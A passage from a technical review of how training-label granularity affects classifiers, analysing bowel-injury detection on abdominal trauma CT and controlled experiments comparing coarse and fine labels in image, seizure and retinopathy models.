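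Rarity doesn't explain much either, at least in the negative class. Patients with another injury make up 27% of the training negatives and outnumber bowel injuries nearly 12 to 1. The bowel injuries are the rare cases. Inherent difficulty probably does contribute, because some signs are common to bowel and other injuries. For instance, free fluid in the abdomen can come from a torn bowel or a bleeding liver.

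### How far "any injury" gets a model

A model can do well on the collection as a whole without recognising bowel injuries. Imagine one that gives every patient with any recorded abdominal injury the same high score and everyone else the same low score. It would rank bowel injuries above all 2,237 uninjured patients and tie with the 839 who had other injuries. With the training set's mix of patients, its AUROC for bowel injury would be

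$$\frac{2237}{3076} \times 1 + \frac{839}{3076} \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

*RSNA 2023 Abdominal Trauma AI Challenge* (Hermans, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eight prize-winning models had an average AUROC of 0.85 for bowel injury, with a range of 0.74 to 0.93. The mix of patients in the competition's test set is confidential, but the organisers tried to balance injuries across the sets, so the mix was probably similar. The winning models may not work like the imaginary one, but an average of 0.85 is no evidence that they can tell bowel injuries from other injuries. The ensemble's 0.64 on the harder test set is also compatible with a high score in the competition. If it separated bowel injuries perfectly from uninjured patients and scored 0.64 against patients with other injuries, its overall AUROC would be 0.90.

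The mix of patients without bowel injury also affects estimates of how often a positive result would be correct. Raythatha and colleagues project that when 2.3% of patients have a bowel injury, only about 3% of the foundation models' positive results would be correct. Their figure appears to use the specificity from the organ-injury group, which assumes that every patient without a bowel injury had injured another organ. With the training set's mix, the same results imply that 6–7% of MedCLIP's positive results and 12–14% of RadDINO's would be correct, although RadDINO's figure relies on patients it had trained on.

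They also suggest using these models to rule out bowel injury, since more than 99% of patients with a negative result would not have it. But that share would be 97.7% even if every patient were cleared without looking at the scan. The two models would also miss 9% and 21% of the injuries.

### Labels for the other organs

The ensemble was trained on much more detailed targets than a yes-or-no bowel label. According to Nischaydnk, some of its networks learned to recognise kidney, liver, spleen and bowel injuries together, and others learned bowel injury alongside active bleeding. The training target for each slice was the patient's label multiplied by how much of the organ was visible in that slice, so a liver injury counted only in slices that showed the liver. The networks were also trained to outline the organs, which improved the team's scores by about 0.01 to 0.03.

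This sort of training should reduce organ confusion, and the ensemble did have the smallest drop. But even if the CNN and the Transformer learned from the bowel label alone, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ensemble also combines many networks and had the strictest threshold of the models whose thresholds can be compared. The missing experiment is to train the same ensemble with and without the other organs' labels.

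Another model trained with detailed labels also detected bowel injury poorly. *The application of deep learning in abdominal trauma diagnosis by CT imaging* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on this collection to report liver, spleen, kidney and bowel injuries, active bleeding and "any injury". Its AUROC for bowel injury was 0.83, slightly below that of the hypothetical any-injury model. It caught 14.9% of bowel injuries at a specificity of 94.3%. (The reported accuracy of 97.8% must be wrong or come from a different threshold, because accuracy cannot be higher than both sensitivity and specificity.) The paper does not separate negatives with other injuries from those with none, so its results don't show whether the extra labels reduced the confusion.

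Newer foundation models have been trained on CT. Wu and colleagues tested several of them zero-shot on scans from the same trauma collection. Their own model, ACT, had an AUROC of 0.746 for bowel injury, based on 24 cases. Merlin, which was trained on abdominal CT, scored 0.538, so training on the right part of the body is not enough. ACT's AUROC for any abdominal injury was 0.73, so its bowel result could come largely from a general sensitivity to injury.

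Wu and colleagues linked ACT's features to phrases from radiology reports, then checked which phrases mattered most to linear probes for 221 diagnoses. A phrase about calcified arteries ranked highest for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis and depression. When they restricted the probes for 86 diagnoses to findings that clinicians considered relevant, the average AUROC did not fall. A similar check could show whether a bowel-injury probe relies on features linked to phrases about the liver.

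Asking a model to show where the injury is might also help. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HoloCT, which can outline a lesion as well as report whether one is present. Across 18 types of lesion, asking for the outline raised HoloCT's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.505 to 0.562. However, two conventional networks in the same study did worse when one model had to find several types of lesion than when each type had its own model. These lesion results don't show whether outlining would stop a model from confusing a bowel injury with a damaged liver.

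### Using the comparison on other detectors

The two-group comparison needs extra labels only for the test cases, so it is easy to apply to other classifiers. For a seizure detector, the two groups could be quiet, normal clips and clips with slowing. The Stanford binary model raised more false alarms than average on clips with slowing. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the groups could be patients without a collapsed lung who have a chest drain and those who don't.

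Both groups should come from the same hospitals, and none of their patients should appear in any model's training data. Developers should also compare models at the same sensitivity, or report two AUROCs, one comparing events with each group. A large gap between the two would show that a model relies heavily on easy negatives, whatever threshold a hospital later chooses.

The existing labels on the trauma scans could help identify the cause of the false alarms, because they grade liver, spleen and kidney injuries as low or high. If organ damage causes the false alarms, high-grade injuries should produce more of them. Rudie and colleagues also provide organ outlines for 206 series of images, so researchers could blank out an injured spleen and run the model again. If the alarm persisted, the scan type or some other injury would be a more likely cause. The collection's uninjured class could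 supply a third group, because it includes patients with fractures and other trauma that the labels do not record. A radiologist would have to identify these patients, but their false alarm rate would help show whether the models confuse injuries to different abdominal organs or respond to any trauma.

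## Controlled experiments on coarse and fine labels

Retraining the trauma ensemble without its organ labels would show what those labels add on one dataset, but not when finer labels help in general. Researchers have mostly studied that question with ordinary photographs, because they can regroup the classes and retrain small networks dozens of times. Each of the main experiments below keeps the images and a coarse final task, such as telling animals from vehicles, fixed and varies only how detailed the training labels are.

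### How a coarse label can leave features unlearned

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, prove that, for a simplified kind of data, coarse labels can stop a network from learning features it will later need. Their example is telling cats from dogs. Most cats share obvious features, such as ear shape. Each breed also has its own features, which are rarer because each breed makes up only a fraction of all cats. A close-up of fur is hard to classify because it may show the breed's markings but no ears.

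In the mathematical version, an image is a set of patches, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers. Each class $y$ (cat or dog) has a common feature $v_y$, and each of its $k$ subclasses has a feature $v_{y,c}$ of its own. A patch contains the common feature, the subclass feature or only noise:

$$x_p = \alpha_p v_y + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \alpha_p v_{y,c} + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \zeta_p$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is close to 1 and $\zeta_p$ is random noise. An easy image has about as many common-feature patches as subclass-feature patches. A hard image has no common-feature patches, but it has a few patches with a faint trace of the other class's common feature, and one very noisy patch, which can mislead the network.

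Hong and colleagues train the network on easy images only. With coarse labels, its error on new easy images approaches zero as $d$ grows, but its error on hard images stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training. With fine labels, both errors approach zero. They convert a breed prediction into "cat" or "dog" by taking the class of the highest-scoring breed.

The proof follows individual neurons. The network starts with random weights, so by chance a small group of neurons responds to each feature. These groups are about the same size, and at first the network responds as strongly to one breed's markings as to the ears. Training then strengthens each group in proportion to how often its feature appears. Ears appear in every easy cat image, but a given breed's markings appear in only about one in $k$, so the neurons for ears grow about $k$ times as fast.

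The network's responses almost stop growing once it classifies its training images confidently, because the gradients of the cross-entropy loss are then small. By that point, the response to the common feature is about $\log d$, and the response to a breed's feature is at most about $(\log d)/k$. With 20 breeds, the response to a breed's feature would be at most about a twentieth of the response to the common feature. The theorem assumes enough subclasses for the response to a breed's feature to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. A hard image contains only the breed's feature, so noise and misleading patches can easily outweigh the network's weak response to it.

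Fine labels remove this imbalance. The network has a separate output for each breed, and every easy image of a Siamese cat contains both the ears and the Siamese markings. The neurons for both features grow at about the same speed, and the network learns both.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that training on a coarse label leaves features unlearned. All the subclasses in this data are about equally common, so rarity doesn't explain the unlearned features, and worst-group training would have nothing to correct.

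### What the proof assumes

Hong and colleagues' proof uses a two-layer network with fixed output weights. Every label is correct, and the features are uncorrelated, equally strong and exactly matched to the label hierarchy. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), specifies that the network gets fresh examples at every training step, so the failure does not come from a shortage of data.

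Coarse labels can fail here even with unlimited data because the training set contains only easy images, which the network can classify without using the breed's markings. A medical equivalent might be a new hospital whose patients lack the usual signs of a disease. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out hard images exaggerates the effect. They suggest that a network trained on a finite dataset with a few hard images could still overfit before it learned the rare features, but they leave this to future work.

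The data model also suits some medical classes better than others. Seizures plausibly share features such as rhythmic activity, with further features specific to each type. The "no seizure" class may have no common feature, because it covers such different recordings. The hard cases also differ, because a hard image in the proof contains only a faint trace of the other class, while a rhythmic artefact can look very much like a seizure.

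Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs with 11 broad groups. They trained networks on finer labels, then retrained them on the broad groups. For a fair comparison, they also trained the baseline network twice, both times on the broad groups. Finer labels reduced the error when there were fewer than about 1,000 fine classes. With many more, the error rose again.

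They also tried artificial fine labels, a control that the Stanford seizure experiment lacked. Random labels gave the worst results of the alternatives. Clustering the images within each broad group gave much better labels than clustering the whole collection at once, which can put images from different broad groups into one fine class. Neither clustering method did as well as the biological classification. Having more labels was not enough by itself, as in the malware experiment with random extra labels.

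### When fine labels make the decision worse

Pirovano and colleagues, in the July 2026 revision of their study, show that training on fine labels can reduce accuracy on the coarse task, even when those labels are correct and meaningful. They took eight classes from each of four standard image collections and grouped each set of eight into two coarse classes of four. One network learned only the two coarse classes. The other learned all eight fine classes, and its probabilities were added up within each coarse class to get a coarse prediction. Both networks had a single hidden layer, often with only 10 neurons, and roughly the same number of parameters. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting weights, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

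On a collection of cursive Japanese characters, the network trained on fine labels was more accurate than the one trained on coarse labels when the training set was small, and less accurate when it was large. The same reversal appeared in the other three image collections and in a dataset of forest types. Adding neurons favoured fine labels, so Pirovano and colleagues compared the results by the number of parameters per training example. Fine labels tended to help when this ratio was high and hurt when it was low. The crossover point differed between datasets, and the results varied widely around the trend.

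Training accuracy suggests why the switch occurs. With little data, both networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the fine-trained one must have generalised better. With more data, the fine-trained network got the coarse label wrong even on some of its training images. A network with 10 hidden neurons has limited capacity, and separating the subclasses probably left less of it for the coarse decision.

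As with the network trained on 757 skin diseases, fine labels add a penalty for confusing subclasses to the coarse loss. When data are scarce, many solutions fit the coarse labels, and the penalty favours one that also separates the subclasses. When data are plentiful relative to the model, they already narrow the choice, and the penalty can pull the network away from the best coarse solution. Pirovano and colleagues suggest testing a compromise:

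$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{coarse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within class}}, \qquad \beta \le 1$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary coarse training and setting it to 1 gives fine training. Developers could try values in between and choose the one that works best on held-out data.

### Boundary redundancy

The effect of fine labels also depends on which subclasses the coarse label groups together. If the task is to separate photographs of animals (cats and dogs) from photographs of vehicles (cars and trucks), a network can rely on paws or wheels and ignore the difference between a cat and a dog. Fine labels force it to learn that difference anyway. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy, because many boundaries between subclasses do not help with the coarse decision.

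If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network must distinguish cats from dogs. Redundancy is low because a network trained on these coarse labels has to find most of the same boundaries as one trained on the fine labels.

In both tasks, the four subclasses form six pairs, two of which lie within a coarse class and are therefore irrelevant to the coarse label. The tasks differ in how hard those two pairs are to separate. In the first task, they are cat and dog, and car and truck, which look alike. In the second, they are cat and truck, and dog and car, which any reasonable network will separate easily.

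The results matched the prediction. The fine-trained network never did better than the coarse-trained one at distinguishing animals from vehicles, but it did consistently better on the task with low redundancy. At intermediate redundancy, fine labels helped only when the training set was small.

These tasks also differ in difficulty, so Pirovano and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the coarse task never changes. The points lie on concentric circles, and the coarse class alternates from each circle to the next. If every circle is its own subclass, the coarse and fine boundaries coincide and redundancy is zero. They then increased redundancy by reassigning some of each circle's points to another subclass of the same coarse class. Reassigning 30% of the points gives a redundancy of 0.3, and the maximum with eight circles is 0.75.

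With zero redundancy, fine labels never made the network less accurate, and they helped when data were scarce. As redundancy rose, the network trained on fine labels became less accurate, and its advantage disappeared at smaller dataset sizes. Since the data points and coarse labels were always the same, this is the best evidence that the choice of subclasses matters.

Measuring redundancy in real data is harder, and Pirovano and colleagues have no general formula for it. They tried two substitutes on different groupings of clothing photographs: how well a simple linear classifier does on the coarse task, and how clearly the two coarse classes separate. Both correlated negatively with the gain from fine labels (−0.62 and −0.43). That fits the theory, but both substitutes mostly measure how easy the coarse task is, and an easy task leaves less room for improvement regardless of its boundaries.

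Pirovano and colleagues also tested three convolutional networks, a more common design for images. All three gained more from fine labels when redundancy was low. The trend with model size was less consistent and reversed in AlexNet, a much larger network with far more parameters than training images. The researchers do not know why it reversed.

These experiments measure only average accuracy on the coarse task. Fine labels could help a rare subclass even if they lower the average slightly, or raise the average without helping that subclass. Pirovano and colleagues could check this by reporting coarse accuracy within each subclass, since their datasets have a fine label for every image.

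### Earlier results with larger networks

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported results much more favourable to fine labels in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*. They trained convolutional networks on either coarse or fine labels and otherwise changed only the size of the output layer.

| Coarse task | Fine classes | Accuracy, coarse labels | Accuracy, fine labels |
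|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Dogs or cats | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetables | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| 10 groups of animals | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| 20 groups of animals, plants and objects | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

Fine labels halved Chen and colleagues' errors in separating animals from vehicles, but never helped Pirovano and colleagues' small network on the same kind of task. Network size may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues used 11.1 million parameters for 50,000 images, or more than 200 per image. When they regrouped the ten classes in nine other ways, the gain from fine labels was always larger than for the natural grouping and reached 2.78 points, which is consistent with boundary redundancy.

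Two further checks make it less likely that fine labels act only as general regularisation. Chen and colleagues added dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. On fruit and vegetables, it raised the coarse-trained network's accuracy by only 0.28 points, compared with 3.5 points for fine labels. Adding a layer barely helped the coarse-trained network on the same task.

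A small share of wrong fine labels removed most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues randomised some of the fine labels for animals and vehicles, while keeping each image in the correct coarse class. Randomising 3% of the fine labels reduced the gain from 0.78 to 0.13 points. Randomising 10% made the network 0.3 points worse than one trained on coarse labels.

Chen and colleagues also concluded that fine labels help less as the number of coarse classes grows. In one collection, the gain was 2.69 points with 5 coarse classes, 2.02 with 10, 0.16 with 15 and 0.01 with 20. They reason that a network has to learn more features to separate more coarse classes, so fine labels add less. If that is right, yes-or-no medical classifiers should benefit most from fine labels.

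However, the amount of data grew with the number of classes. Each coarse class has 2,500 training images, so the 5-class experiment used 12,500 images and the 20-class experiment used 50,000. Pirovano and colleagues' results suggest that the extra data alone could shrink the gain from fine labels. Chen and colleagues' own results also suggest this, because fine labels clearly helped with all 20 classes when they used less than 40% of the images. In the skin study by Esteva and colleagues, where the images stayed the same, fine labels helped more with nine categories than with three. The number of coarse classes therefore does not reliably predict how much fine labels help.

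### Why fine labels helped the seizure detector

Saab and colleagues found that the 26-label seizure model was clearly more accurate than the binary detector. Coarse labels should have done better according to the size trend in Pirovano and colleagues' experiments, because the binary detector had only about 0.09 parameters per training clip. No experiment has established why the 26-label model was more accurate, but there are at least three plausible reasons.

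The total number of clips may greatly overstate how much the detector could learn about seizures. It had 14.5 parameters for each clip with a seizure note. If the notes were as unreliable as in Saab and colleagues' 2020 study, it had about 39 for each of those clips that contained a real seizure onset. Because of the 25-to-1 sampling, the binary model may have trained on each positive clip about 160 times over 200 rounds, and on each negative clip about six times. It could therefore have overfitted the seizures despite having millions of other clips. Pirovano and colleagues used roughly balanced classes in most of their experiments, so their ratio does not show which clips to count.

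A second possible reason is that the extra labels marked useful boundaries, such as the one between spikes and seizures. Fine labels with low redundancy can still help when a network has few parameters relative to its training data. In the circle experiment, they remained useful on the larger datasets even though the networks had only about 600 to 670 parameters, or about 0.13 per point with 5,000 training points.

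But many of the boundaries between the 26 attributes have nothing to do with seizures. Distinguishing drowsy patients from awake ones, for instance, probably adds little. Removing such labels should have improved the detector if it had been short of capacity, but the version without nine of them did about equally well, so the detector seems to have had enough capacity for labels it didn't need. The attributes can also occur together in one clip, unlike the subclasses in the controlled experiments, so the idea of a boundary between each pair applies only loosely.

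The third possible reason is noise in the seizure notes, which the controlled experiments do not reproduce. Hong and colleagues assume that every label is correct, and Chen and colleagues randomised only the fine labels. In both studies, the coarse label follows from the fine one, so a fine label cannot correct a coarse one. At Stanford, a note such as "spike" or "movement" was a separate observation, so it could be right even when the seizure label was wrong. The detector also needs more examples to learn the same thing when some seizure labels are wrong, so its training set would behave like a smaller one.

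Training both models on 1%, 10% and all of the clips would help test these explanations. If the gain shrank steadily as data grew, the size trend would apply to the detector too, and the Stanford dataset would be too small to reach the crossover. Repeating the comparison with wider networks would show whether capacity matters. Both experiments need only the existing recordings and notes.

### Comparisons in medical images

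Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, seems a natural clinical test of coarse against fine labels. Doctors grade it in five steps, from none to proliferative (the most severe), while a screening programme may only need to know whether to refer the patient. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing an earlier network that gave a yes-or-no answer with one that predicted all five grades. The AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986.

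Krause and colleagues introduced the five-grade labels alongside several other changes and did not test the labels separately. Sharper images alone raised the AUROC to 0.960. The rest of the gain came from a combination of the five grades, more training images, a newer network design and other adjustments to training.

The grades may have only a small effect on the decision to refer patients with moderate or worse disease, because that decision depends on just one of the four boundaries between the five grades and because the training set was very large, with about 1.7 million images. But five grades have a practical advantage even if they don't improve that decision. Krause and colleagues could use the same network to detect disease at or above any grade from mild to proliferative, so a clinic could change its referral rule without collecting new labels. *ORDER-DR*, a more recent study,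 also trains on five grades and adds up the probabilities of the top three to get a referral score.

*A Multiscale Approach for Whole-Slide Image Segmentation of five Tissue Classes*, a study of bladder cancer slides, comes closer to a direct comparison. It compares 14 pairs of models for finding urothelium, the tissue lining the bladder. One model in each pair was trained to separate urothelium from everything else, and the other was trained on six classes. The six-class model had the higher F1 score for urothelium in nine pairs, a split that chance could easily produce. Where the binary model scored higher, its lead was at most 0.9 points.

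*Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) reports that, on chest CT, binary classifiers had a higher AUROC than a multilabel one for focal diseases such as nodules (small, round spots in the lung). Patients with nodules often had other diseases too, and the researchers suspect that the binary model was detecting those larger, easier abnormalities. A multilabel model is trained with separate labels for these diseases, which may make it less likely to mistake them for nodules. If so, it could have a lower AUROC on these patients and still be better at finding nodules. Testing both models on patients whose only abnormality is a nodule, and on patients who have the other diseases but no nodule, would show which one recognises nodules rather than the diseases that accompany them.
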